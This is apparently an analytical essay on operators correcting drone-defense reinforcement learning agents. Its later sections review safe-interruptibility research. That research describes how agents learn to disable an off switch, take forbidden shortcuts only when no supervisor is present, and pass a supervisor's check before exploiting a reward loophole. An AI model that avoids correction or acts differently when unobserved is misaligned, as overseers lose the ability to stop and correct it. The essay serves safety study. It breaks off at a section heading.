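The dropout rate is also a concern. Of the thirty people who consented, only eleven both flew the drones and finished the survey, and the researchers don't say when or why the other nineteen left. Those nineteen may include people who found the second round dull or confusing.

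#### What less effort would mean

Despite these problems, correction was probably easier. The agents could win about 80 per cent of attacks without help, so a participant in the second round could just watch most of the time. Doing that in the first round would have left five drones without useful direction.

But this also makes the finding less valuable. Operators might report a low workload because correction is an efficient way to stay in charge, or because they weren't doing very much. The researchers don't report how often participants intervened, how many drones they redirected, or how long they kept control, so we can't tell which. In his thesis, Islam warns that relying too much on AI can create a false sense of security and make operators less alert. An operator in that state would probably also report low mental demand.

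A third round in which participants only watched the agents would have helped. If correcting the agents was about as demanding as watching them, the interventions added little effort. If watching alone was tiring, better agents wouldn't relieve the operator much, because someone would still have to watch them.

### Did the operator and the agent win more together?

Islam and colleagues state in the preprint's abstract that human-AI collaboration outperforms both human control and fully autonomous agents. Neither the preprint nor the thesis gives the share of attacks that participants won while correcting agents, which would be the obvious evidence. The workshop paper already claims that mixed teams do better, but it was written before anyone had taken part in a correction round.

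The researchers seem to rely on two other results. First, the agents trained on corrections succeeded, but they flew alone, so they are an example of full autonomy. Second, participants rated their own performance higher when correcting than when steering by hand. They may well have won more often, but if the trained agents win 80 per cent of attacks by themselves and people steering by hand win 64 per cent, a participant who made no corrections in the second round would also have won more often than in the first.

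Beating full human control is therefore an easy test for correction on this task. Showing that the operator contributes something requires a success rate above that of the agents alone, and this is harder than it sounds. Suppose the agents alone win 80 of every 100 attacks. Let r be the share of the 20 losing attacks that the operator rescues, and s the share of the 80 winning attacks that the operator spoils. Then:

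wins per 100 attacks = 80 + 20r − 80s

Suppose the agents alone would win 80 of 100 attacks. An operator who rescues half of the losing attacks and spoils one in twenty of the winning ones gets 80 + 10 − 4 = 86 wins. If the operator spoils one in five instead, the total is 80 + 10 − 16 = 74, which is worse than leaving the agents alone. Because there are four times as many winning attacks as losing ones, the operator has to be at least four times as likely to rescue a losing attack as to spoil a winning one to avoid reducing the number of wins.

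Improving on an agent's results by correcting it gets harder as the agent improves. The agents that trained on corrections won about 95 per cent of attacks. To avoid lowering that rate, an operator correcting them would have to be at least 19 times as likely to rescue a losing attack as to spoil a winning one. Someone who rescued half of the losses could spoil no more than about 2.6 per cent of the wins. Successful training on corrections therefore weakens the case for further corrections, unless the operator is very good at spotting the agent's mistakes or has an aim other than winning.

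There are some signs that operators could win attacks that the agents would lose. The trained agents tend to catch the intruder quickly and directly, while the two participants whose flights the researchers plotted spread the drones over more of the map and took longer. Islam and colleagues suggest that this approach might help in the difficult cases where the agents fail. They could have tested this by giving people the attacks that the agents had lost, from the same starting positions, and counting how many the people won.

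Readers can't calculate the missing win rate from the number of saved recordings either. The researchers kept 500 winning episodes from the correction round. If the total was 520, participants won 96 per cent of the time; if it was 780, they won 64 per cent. Under the published schedule, eleven people flying 30 to 40 attacks each would produce 330 to 440 episodes, fewer than the 500 saved wins. Perhaps some participants flew more than the schedule asked for, or some people who never completed the survey also contributed.

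Only Arabneydi and colleagues looked directly at an operator and trained agents defending the airport together. In their decoy attack, the agents failed alone and succeeded when a human expert helped. An operator can therefore sometimes save a defense that would otherwise fail, so r is above zero for at least one kind of attack. But this was a single illustrated case with one expert, and the attack was designed to fool the agents. The researchers didn't count how often the expert made things worse in ordinary attacks, and nobody tried to stop the same decoys by steering all five drones by hand.

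The win rate might still be recoverable. The platform can store every episode, and Islam and colleagues offer their data on request. If they kept the episodes that participants lost, counting them would take very little work. The answer would be reasonably precise, too. With 385 attacks and a true success rate of 85 per cent, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so an improvement of 5 points over the agents alone would probably be visible. (The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because attacks flown by the same person aren't independent.)

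### What the attacks left out

Even a good win rate would leave much of the original argument for correction untested, because that argument was about situations nobody foresaw. The random point on the intruder's route makes each attack different, but the agents had trained on thousands of attacks from the same scenario. Nothing in the correction round was new to them in the way a decoy attack was. Agents should do especially well under these conditions, and operators should have little to add, so the study may underestimate what a person could contribute in unfamiliar situations.

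Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their study has only one enemy and perfect communication between the drones. The results may not carry over to a larger attack. More attackers would make full control harder, which could increase the advantage of correction, but they would also give the operator more agents to watch. An unreliable radio link would affect both methods, but manual control depends on the link the whole time, while agents can carry on without it.

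The task also contained no ethical choice, such as whether to accept a risk to people on the ground. The researchers made every approaching drone hostile, left out bystanders, and deliberately gave the defending drones no weapons that could directly endanger people. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether operators use an override to apply moral judgement, or whether they apply it well.

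The researchers could have included such a decision using the same simulator. It already labels each approaching drone's payload as safe, unknown, moderate or dangerous, though the agents' twelve inputs don't include the label. The researchers could have mixed harmless drones in with the attackers, told the operators how to recognise the harmless ones, and counted how often the operators called the defenders off in time.

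## Do other comparisons of humans, agents and mixed teams agree?

Islam and colleagues never published how often an operator and trained agents win together, but researchers in other fields have measured the equivalent many times. Most of them studied people at a desk who get advice from an AI system, which is quite different from flying drones. Their results still matter for the airport because they suggest that adding a person to a good machine often makes performance worse.

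### Do teams beat their better member?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone, and both together, giving 370 comparisons in all. The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a lead of 5 points.

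On average, the teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever member did better alone by 0.23. (The second comparison is slightly biased against teams, because luck is more likely to have inflated the better of two measured averages.) Results also varied a lot. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat its better member in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44 per cent.

Results varied by type of task. Teams scored 0.27 below their better member on decision tasks, where people choose among options or give a number. They scored 0.19 above their better member on creative tasks such as writing, but that gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Flying a drone is closer to the decision tasks, since the airport agent chooses between two turns at every step.

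Whether the people or the AI system performed better alone mattered even more. The team beat both by 0.46 when the people were better, but did worse than the AI system by 0.54 when the system was better. The airport belongs in the second group, because the trained agents won more attacks than the people did.

One experiment shows the contrast clearly, because the researchers kept the interface, the pool of participants and the accuracy of the AI system the same and changed only the task:

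| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI system misidentified 27 of every 100 birds, and the team got 17 more right, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the system's 27 errors. With the hotel reviews, the number of correct answers that people changed to wrong ones exceeded the number of errors they corrected by four per hundred reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

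The pattern also holds for newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments on generative AI and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had found 420 usable papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than their better member alone, by 0.35. Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI system alone, and the shortfall drops to 0.20 without eight outliers among them. The researchers' checks on the agents' work were small, but the result is so close to the earlier one that extraction errors probably don't explain it.

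Neither analysis tests correction directly. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's suggestion. That person could reject a bad suggestion before it did any harm, whereas a running agent acts on its mistakes unless someone stops it.

Experiments on shared control of a moving vehicle are more similar to the airport setting but rarer. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people handled some of a craft's controls as it flew through rings, and either another person or an AI agent handled the rest. The teams with an agent did worse than the all-human teams. People made more control movements when their partner was an agent, although the agent acted about as often as a human partner, and the researchers think this overcompensation disrupted the team. Nobody could override anyone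 else, so the experiment is better evidence about flying alongside an agent than about correcting one.

Some ways of combining people and machines do outperform both. In one experiment from the 2024 analysis, a model classified the images on which its confidence was higher than a person's predicted confidence, and people classified the rest. Together they got 84 per cent right, compared with 75 per cent for the model alone and 67 per cent for people alone. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that pooled answers from people and AI did better than either alone, because the two make different mistakes. But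 pooling gives a doctor only one vote among several, which is much less authority than the power to overrule.

### When is an override worth it?

The arithmetic for winning and losing attacks also works for single decisions, and adding costs makes it more realistic. Suppose an agent takes the right action 90 times in 100. As before, r is the share of errors that the operator puts right, and s the share of right actions that the operator spoils. Let B be the cost of an error by the agent, and C the cost of an error that the operator introduces. Then:

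gain per 100 decisions = 10rB − 90sC

For an agent that gets 90 of 100 decisions right, r must be nine times s to break even if B and C are both 1. An operator who fixes 60 per cent of the errors but spoils 10 per cent of the right actions gains 6 decisions and loses 9, so the team gets only 87 right.

The answer can reverse when an agent's error and a needless override do unequal harm. Suppose an error by the agent lets an intruder through, which counts as 50 units of harm, while a needless override only sends a drone on a detour, which counts as 1. The operator who spoiled 10 per cent of the right actions now prevents 300 units of harm and causes 9. With weights like these, an operator should step in even when only slightly doubtful. But if the detour opens a gap that lets a second intruder in, a needless override does serious harm too.

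An equivalent condition is easier to check in practice. Among the overrides that change the outcome, the share that improve it must be greater than C/(B + C). If the costs B and C are equal, the share must be more than half. If B is 50 and C is 1, it must be more than only about 2 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how reliable the agent is.

The comparison so far is between the team and the agent alone. If the operator could get 95 decisions right by hand, the team has to beat 95 as well. Even an operator who never replaced a correct action with a wrong one would then have to fix more than half of the agent's errors.

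*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) turns the same trade-off into a rule for switching control. The researchers model how likely the human is to override, then derive the threshold at which human intervention becomes worthwhile. In a test where a quadrotor had to hold a set altitude, switching by this rule gave a lower cost than leaving either the human or the autopilot in charge throughout. So a team can outperform both of its members if a calculation determines when the human takes control, whereas the operator at the airport has to judge this by eye.

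### Professionals and real operations

No published study of a real operation appears to compare how professionals perform when correcting a reinforcement learning agent with how they perform when doing the same work entirely by hand. The nearest evidence comes from clothing sales and bail decisions.

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts and managers can override it. If no manager steps in, the algorithm's price takes effect, the same default as at the airport. The algorithm works from demand forecasts and is not a reinforcement learning agent. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked managers' overrides for a random selection of products without telling the managers.

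The first experiment covered only overrides that a forecast had ranked in the worse half. Blocking these for 15 days raised profit on the products by 237 per cent. The second experiment covered overrides of every quality in eight countries for 13 days. Blocking them cut revenue on the affected products by 38 per cent and had no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the better-ranked half reduced profit. The managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm's data missed, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary it.

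Huelden and colleagues suggest using the forecast to block bad overrides and let good ones through. That makes sense for a shop, but it would give software a veto over the operator, while the airport proposal is meant to give the operator a veto over the software. Their experimental method would be more useful for the airport proposal, because researchers could block a random half of the overrides in the simulator and measure how often overrides improved the outcome of an attack and how often they made it worse, without putting anyone at risk.

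Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm recommends whether to release each defendant before trial, and the judge can overrule it. The researchers compared each judge's decisions with an estimate of what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

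The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information that it lacked. Islam and colleagues claim that operators have this advantage, and the study suggests that some people do but most may not. Unlike drone operators, judges have to decide every case, so they can't miss one while looking elsewhere.

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with professional crews in a series of exercises called DASH. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI Boosts Battle Management Speed Accuracy*, reports that in the second exercise the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. In the third, at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the human planners, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The tools proposed plans for people to consider, so the exercises don't test whether a professional can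 catch an agent already carrying out a bad plan.

Training probably improves corrections. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), operators redirected a robot by placing waypoints, much as the airport participants did. Novices stepped in early, and their waypoints often caused detours, while experts placed waypoints consistently and led the robot away from trouble. Expertise explained only a modest part of the variation, but most of the airport participants had never controlled a drone, so they may have given worse corrections than professionals would.

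### Do takeovers make better training data?

*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) also supports the claim about training data. The researchers tested the claim on real robot arms with three tasks: scooping rice into a bowl, putting a pen in a box, and folding trousers. They first trained a policy to copy 20 full demonstrations. An operator then watched the robot and took over when it was going wrong, and the system recorded each takeover along with the moments just before it. After 20 takeovers, the researchers retrained the policy on all the data collected so far, then did another round of 20.

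For comparison, they trained other policies on 40 and 60 full demonstrations. Rice scores are the average grams moved in 45 seconds, and the rest are percentages of the maximum score:

| Task and camera position | 40 full | 20 full, 20 takeovers | 60 full | 20 full, 40 takeovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rice, camera on the arm | 19.8 g | 35.4 g | 41.0 g | 49.2 g |
| Pen, camera on the arm | 60% | 100% | 60% | 90% |
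| Pen, camera on the scene | 40% | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Trousers, camera on the arm | 57.5% | 70% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Trousers, camera on the scene | 45% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

The policies trained with takeovers did better in all ten comparisons. Each score comes from only ten trials, so the lead of 90 to 60 per cent with the pen is a difference of three trials and could easily be luck. The consistency across comparisons is more convincing than any single one, although they aren't independent, because the larger sets of recordings contain the smaller ones.

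Takeovers also took less time to record. For the rice task, the set with 40 takeovers lasted 466 seconds in total, compared with 869 seconds for 60 full demonstrations. These figures exclude the time the operator spent watching the robot while it performed well. Total human time could therefore be longer with takeovers, especially once the policy seldom fails.

This result agrees with the airport study, even though the robots learned by copying and the drones learned from rewards. Moletta and colleagues corrected the same policy they went on to improve, which is closer to DAgger than training new agents from scratch would be. But their starting policies had a lot to fix, scoring only 30 to 40 per cent on the pen and trousers. On the rice task, the lead from takeovers shrank from 79 per cent to 20 per cent as the data grew. Zhao and colleagues started with a policy that already succeeded 90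 per cent of the time and found that copying corrections made it worse. Corrections may therefore be most valuable early in training, though the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

As at the airport, the researchers tested the finished policies without a human, so the scores measure training and not teamwork.

### Is it less work?

The best recent evidence on effort comes from *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026), in which 24 people, mostly from a university, tried to drive a simulated flock into a pen in virtual reality. The flock represented groups that nobody can command directly, such as birds near an airfield. Participants could move it only through a helper that acted like a sheepdog, and they had 90 seconds to pen as many of the flock's 25 members as they could.

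Each person controlled the helper in two ways. Under direct control, they steered it with a joystick. Under the semi-autonomous method, they pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop", and the helper worked out its own path from the shape of the flock. After a practice run with each method, they herded one flock that tended to stay together and one that scattered more easily. Unlike the airport study, this one varied which method came first, so practice can't easily explain the difference.

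People penned about 20 of the 25 with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. Average workload on the 21-point NASA-TLX was 9.66 with the buttons and 11.87 with the joystick. Both differences were statistically significant. The drop in workload was modest compared with the doubling in performance. The buttons' performance advantage was no greater with the flock that scattered more easily.

The experiment supports the idea that handing over the steering makes a job easier. It doesn't test correction of a trained agent, because the researchers designed the helper's behaviours by hand and participants chose every command. The researchers also didn't test the helper on its own. It already knew where the pen was, so a simple program that alternated between flanking and driving might have done well without human commands.

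Ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick despite the results. One liked "to have control over the agent at all times". When asked for their ideal controls, fourteen people described a mixture of the two, and some wanted to be able to override the automatic behaviour with the joystick, which is close to what the airport operators had. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) found a similar tension with assistive robots in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. More autonomy improved performance but reduced the users' feeling of being in control.

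Correcting an agent also requires watching for mistakes that may not come, which the herding game did not involve. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that constant vigilance tires people and limits how long, and on what scale, they can supervise a learning robot. They offer this as motivation for a system that needs no supervisor, not as a measurement of fatigue. In *HELP* (2026), a project on improving robots after their initial training, two people typically supervise twelve robots, with one taking over the robots remotely and the other resetting the scenes on the floor. This suggests that dividing the work can make supervision manageable, at least for robots that can wait for help, which the airport drones cannot.

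### When full human control should still win

A weak agent is the clearest reason to do everything by hand. Suppose an agent gets 40 decisions in 100 right, and the operator fixes 70 per cent of its errors and spoils 5 per cent of its good actions. The team gets 40 + 42 − 2 = 80 right. An operator who could get 90 right by hand would do better without the agent, because they miss some of its many errors. The result was similar in an experiment from the 2024 analysis, in which people edited summaries drafted by an AI system. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the system's drafts and 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

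This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that teams do best when people are better than the AI system, because in nearly all of those teams the system only advised and the person made every final decision. A weak agent can give useful advice and still be a bad choice to run an operation by default.

Rare tasks also favour full human control. The airport agents needed thousands of simulated attacks to become good, and an organisation is unlikely to build a simulator for an operation it will carry out only once or twice. If the agent has no track record, the operator can't tell how often it is right, and so can't judge how readily to override it. The operator may be out of practice too, but can draw on experience of other work.

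When people have plenty of time to decide, the main reason for letting an agent act first no longer applies. An engineer planning next month's maintenance on a power grid can consider every switch and ask an agent for suggestions without letting it carry them out. But if the agent is the better planner, the evidence from hotel reviews and bail hearings suggests that extra time alone won't make the engineer's changes to its suggestions better.

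## Will an agent accept correction or learn to avoid it?

An override often reduces an agent's reward. When an operator at the airport pulls a drone off a chase, the drone moves away from the intruder, and its small reward for closing the gap turns negative. If the agent keeps learning while people override it, it may learn to avoid situations in which they step in. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the agent having a concept of an operator, because the agent only has to learn that some situations lead to low reward.

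*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay in and sort. Shutdowns meant only to deal with the rain have changed which job the robot prefers.

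### What safe interruptibility means

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if its policy, despite interruptions during training, approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such an agent does not avoid interruptions. It also does not seek them out, as an agent might if the operator's actions earned more reward than its own.

The definition assumes that the designers chose the right reward. It protects the robot's original task from the side effects of the shutdowns. But an operator sometimes overrides an agent because the reward left something out, such as the people in a car park below the drones, and the definition then protects the wrong policy.

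Formally, an interruption replaces the agent's policy for a while:

policy followed = θI × interruption policy + (1 − θI) × agent's policy

In the simplest case, I is 1 when someone calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise. θ is the probability that the agent then complies. It would be natural to set θ to 1, but an agent that always complied might never find out what happens when it carries on, and so might never learn the task. The proofs therefore let θ start lower and rise towards 1. One suitable schedule is:

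θ = 1 − c′/√n

Here n is the number of times the agent has been in that situation, and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ at 1, the agent complies 90 per cent of the time after 100 visits and 99 per cent after 10,000. A smaller constant makes the agent more obedient from the start but slows its learning. Gradual compliance is fine in a simulator, but an operator defending a real airport needs the drone to obey the first time.

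Orseau and Armstrong also addressed the worry that a highly intelligent agent would inevitably resist shutdown. They proved that even an idealised agent, one that learns to do well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense. No real computer could run that agent, so the proof shows only that intelligence and interruptibility are compatible. They left open whether the property extends to methods that search directly for a good policy, and how to handle interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as maintenance at two every morning. A good agent would prepare for these, but an agent can't do so if it acts as if no interruption will ever come.

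### Why the update rule matters

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalize the problem. Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent carries out the action its policy chooses. They add a rule that determines the agent's actual action from its policy and the current state. This rule can represent the override switch φ, a worn motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed. They then work out which policy each learning method ends up with.

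Suppose a drone can take one of two routes. Route A pays 10, but it passes a checkpoint where a supervisor stops the drone half the time, and a stopped drone earns 0. Route B pays 8 and avoids the supervisor. At the checkpoint the agent has two actions, "continue", which is worth 10, and "stop", which is worth 0. It always chooses to continue, and half the time the supervisor replaces that with a stop. (There is no discounting here, to keep the numbers simple.)

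Q-learning, the method behind the airport agents, moves the value of choosing route A towards this target:

r + max Q(checkpoint, a) = 0 + max(10, 0) = 10

The target uses the value of the best action available at the checkpoint, regardless of what the drone does there. When the supervisor stops the drone, the system records that stopping earned 0, which matches its existing estimate. The value of "continue" stays at 10 because the drone didn't continue. Route A therefore also stays at 10, ahead of route B, and the agent keeps choosing it however often the supervisor steps in.

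Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the next action that the agent takes and not the best one:

r + Q(checkpoint, a′)

If a′ is the action the drone carried out, the target is 10 when the drone gets through and 0 when the supervisor stops it. Suppose the agent's estimate for route A starts at 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first stop lowers the estimate to 9, and the next successful trip raises it to 9.1. If the supervisor stops every other trip, starting with the first, the estimate falls to about 7.5 after the fifth trip. This is below the estimate of 8 for route B, which has no supervisor, so the agent switches to route B. With more trips on route A, the estimate would settle around the average, ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

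Langlois and Everitt call this version Empirical Sarsa. In another version, Virtual Sarsa, a′ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the supervisor replaced that action. The agent's policy at the checkpoint is to continue, so the target is 10 and the agent stays on route A. Orseau and Armstrong had already proposed the same small change to make Sarsa safely interruptible.

The result also depends on which action the system logs. Suppose that when the supervisor stops the drone, the log still records the action the agent chose, "continue". "Continue" will then appear to yield a reward of 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so its value will fall to about 5 and Q-learning will switch to route B as well. A programmer who had never thought about oversight could set up the log this way by accident.

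A Q-learning agent that stays on route A earns 5 per trip on average when it could earn 8. This is an exception to how people often describe reinforcement learning, as producing whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Some other methods do fit that description. Evolution strategies, for example, repeatedly try out whole policies and keep the ones that score best. They would settle on route B because a policy's score includes every stop.

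### The off-switch experiment

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested two neural-network agents on a problem much like this one. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point for every step. Its path leads through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. It can also take a longer path over a button that disables the interruption.

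The agent A2C, which learns from the results of its own current behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extended form of deep Q-learning, did not. As the logging example would suggest, the researchers had to change Rainbow's code to get this result, so that it learned from the action it carried out and not the one it had proposed. They also had to switch off its usual multi-step return, which makes the agent partly sensitive to what happens after each choice. They trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results describe training that went reasonably well.

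Leike and colleagues used the two agents to illustrate the standard distinction between *off-policy* methods, which can learn about one policy while following another, and *on-policy* methods, which learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt found that this distinction doesn't decide the outcome. They ran four simpler methods on the off-switch grid and on a smaller version of another of Leike and colleagues' grids, in which the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal. Drinking earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random.

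| Learning method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning even though it is an on-policy method, because the behavior depends on which next action the update uses. Its runs were less stable, and some switched back and forth between the two strategies late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

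No method got both the off-switch test and the whisky test right. Q-learning leaves the off switch alone, but it also drinks the whisky, because its estimates leave out anything that will later interfere with its choices, whether that is a person stepping in or damage to the agent. A drone trained this way might fly straight through an area where jamming scrambles its commands, as if every turn it chose there would still happen.

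Designers can sometimes get around this by logging human overrides and faults differently. If the system records the executed action when a person overrides the agent, but the chosen action when a fault interferes, Q-learning should ignore the person's overrides and learn to avoid the fault. The software must tell the two apart, which may be hard when a drone fails to turn. Langlois and Everitt add that the approach works only if the interference depends on what the policy would do at that moment, not on the policy as a whole.

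Another experiment tested the methods with a flawed reward, which gave 3 for exploiting a loophole in a real task and 2 for doing the task properly. A supervisor first checked each policy in a simulation. If the supervisor saw the agent use the loophole, it forced the agent to abort, for a reward of −3. The Q-learning agent kept trying to use the loophole and getting caught, and its average reward fell from about 2 early in training to nearly −3. Evolution strategies produced a policy that passed the check and then used the loophole in the real task.

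Evolution strategies did best by the usual measure, but Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent is preferable because its repeated failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The same reasoning applies to an operator, who can only correct behaviour they can see.

### Could the airport agents learn to avoid overrides?

The airport agents use a form of deep Q-learning, so their one-step update has the same protection as in the example.

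Islam and colleagues also used the n-step loss, which counts the rewards from several executed steps and is the feature that Leike and colleagues switched off. On route A, a two-step target includes whatever happened at the checkpoint, so it is 10 on some trips and 0 on others, with an average of 5. The agent then has to compromise between a one-step target of 10 and a two-step target that averages 5. If λ is the weight on the two-step loss, the compromise that minimises the total is:

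Q(A) = (10 + 5λ)/(1 + λ)

With equal weights, this gives 7.5, and the agent switches to route B. With λ at 0.5, it gives about 8.3, and the agent stays on route A. The agent switches when λ is above two thirds. So an agent that uses Q-learning can still learn to avoid a supervisor, depending on a setting that its designers probably chose to speed up training. Leike and colleagues saw a similar effect in the whisky grid, where Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky once its returns covered three steps.

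This probably did little harm at the airport, because nobody overrode an agent while it was learning. The recorded corrections could even have drawn the new agents towards the places where operators stepped in. They came only from episodes that the defenders won, so every override in the data came before a win, and the n-step loss could make those places look better than they were. Nobody has tested this, and the agents' own flights would have diluted any effect.

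An airport agent also has few ways to escape correction. It can only turn left or right, and the platform gives the operator's commands priority whatever the agent does, so it has no equivalent of the button. Its twelve inputs don't show whether anyone is watching. If it learned from live overrides, the most it could do is drift towards positions where operators had seldom stepped in.

#### Five agents learning at once

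Using several agents can create a problem even if each agent on its own would not learn to avoid overrides. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) proved that interrupting one Q-learning agent can affect its teammates when each agent sees only its own actions.

The proof uses a simple game in which two drones each receive a reward of 1 if they turn the same way, and 0 otherwise. Without intervention, the second drone turns left 90 per cent of the time, so the first drone should turn left too. If an operator forces the second drone to turn right half the time, it turns left only 45 per cent of the time. Turning right then earns the first drone an average reward of 0.55, and turning left earns 0.45. Since the first drone can't see that an operator was involved, it learns to turn right. Once the operator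 stops intervening, turning right is the wrong choice 90 per cent of the time.

The airport drones are in much the same position, because they share a team reward and none of them observes what the others do. If an operator kept sending one drone to cover the north during training, the other four might learn to leave the north open.

El Mhamdi and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to let each agent observe every agent's actions, so that it can attribute a bad result to the right cause. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, though, and five drones with two possible turns each already have 32 joint actions. The second is to tell every agent when someone has interrupted any of them, and to leave those steps out of the training data.

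The second remedy is simple, but it discards the corrections that Islam and colleagues wanted the agents to learn from. It also works only if the decision to interrupt depends solely on the state and actions in the agents' model. An operator who calls the drones off a police patrol uses information that the agents don't have. If the system deletes those steps, the remaining data contain only approaches that nobody objected to, and approaching an unidentified drone will look safer than it is.

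Obedience also rises more slowly in a larger team. In the schedule for m agents, an m-th root replaces the square root of n. With five agents and c′ set to 1, each agent would comply about 84 per cent of the time after 10,000 visits to a situation, compared with 99 per cent for a single agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed this schedule for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect real systems could use a faster one.

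#### How far the proofs reach

The proofs for Q-learning cover agents that store a separate value for every combination of state and action in a table and keep trying every combination indefinitely. The airport agents do neither. Their inputs are distances in metres, so they may never encounter exactly the same state twice. They also use a neural network, so an update after an override also changes the values of similar states where nobody intervened.

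El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work. They warned that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into, and suggested training more often on experience from long after the last interruption. Rainbow's indifference to the off switch is evidence that the result can carry over to a network, but it comes from a grid of at most a hundred cells. It is reasonable to expect a deep Q-learning agent to be less prone to avoiding overrides than one trained with A2C, but this is not guaranteed.

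### Ignoring an override doesn't teach the agent anything

An agent that ignores overrides when it learns doesn't resist them, but it also doesn't learn what the human wanted. Suppose the supervisor stops the drone on route A because the route sometimes passes over a crowd. The Q-learning agent never learns the reason, so it sets off along route A every time, and the supervisor has to be there to stop it.

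To change the agent's behaviour, designers have to put the correction into training in some other way, such as a loss that makes the agent imitate the operator or a penalty for needing correction. A penalty again gives the agent a reason to avoid correction. RLIF, a method by Luo and colleagues, gives a reward of −1 to the action just before an intervention. Under RLIF, route A would be worth about −0.5 and route B would be worth 0, so the agent would choose route B, as its designers intended.

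Whether that is a good result depends on why nobody intervenes on route B. If the route is safe, the agent has learned what the supervisor wanted, but if the supervisor can't see the route, the agent has learned to go where no one is watching. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't distinguish them.

Leike and colleagues showed in another of their grids that agents can easily learn to avoid correction. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut loses 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing if the supervisor is absent, and it can observe whether the supervisor is there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, had not learned to avoid interruptions on the off-switch grid, but that protection applies only when a supervisor replaces the agent's actions. A penalty is part of the reward,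 which Q-learning learns to maximize.

A designer could reduce this risk by separating overrides from training. While the drones are in use, overrides would replace the agent's actions without affecting its learning. Between operations, people would review the recorded corrections, decide which ones reflect a lasting preference, and train the agent on those. The airport study used a similar approach but without the review. The drawback is that the agent would repeat its mistake for the rest of the operation.

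A more ambitious idea is to make the agent uncertain about its own reward. It would treat the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what people want, and an override as further evidence. If a supervisor stopped it on route A, it would have reason to think the route is worth less than 10 to the people in charge. Leike and colleagues list this among the proposed solutions, along with learning the reward from human feedback, and note that such techniques needed to work on larger problems and with less data. The agent could still misread an override. It might conclude that the supervisor dislikes route A, when the objection was to flying over that particular crowd.

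### Agents that plan and take orders in words

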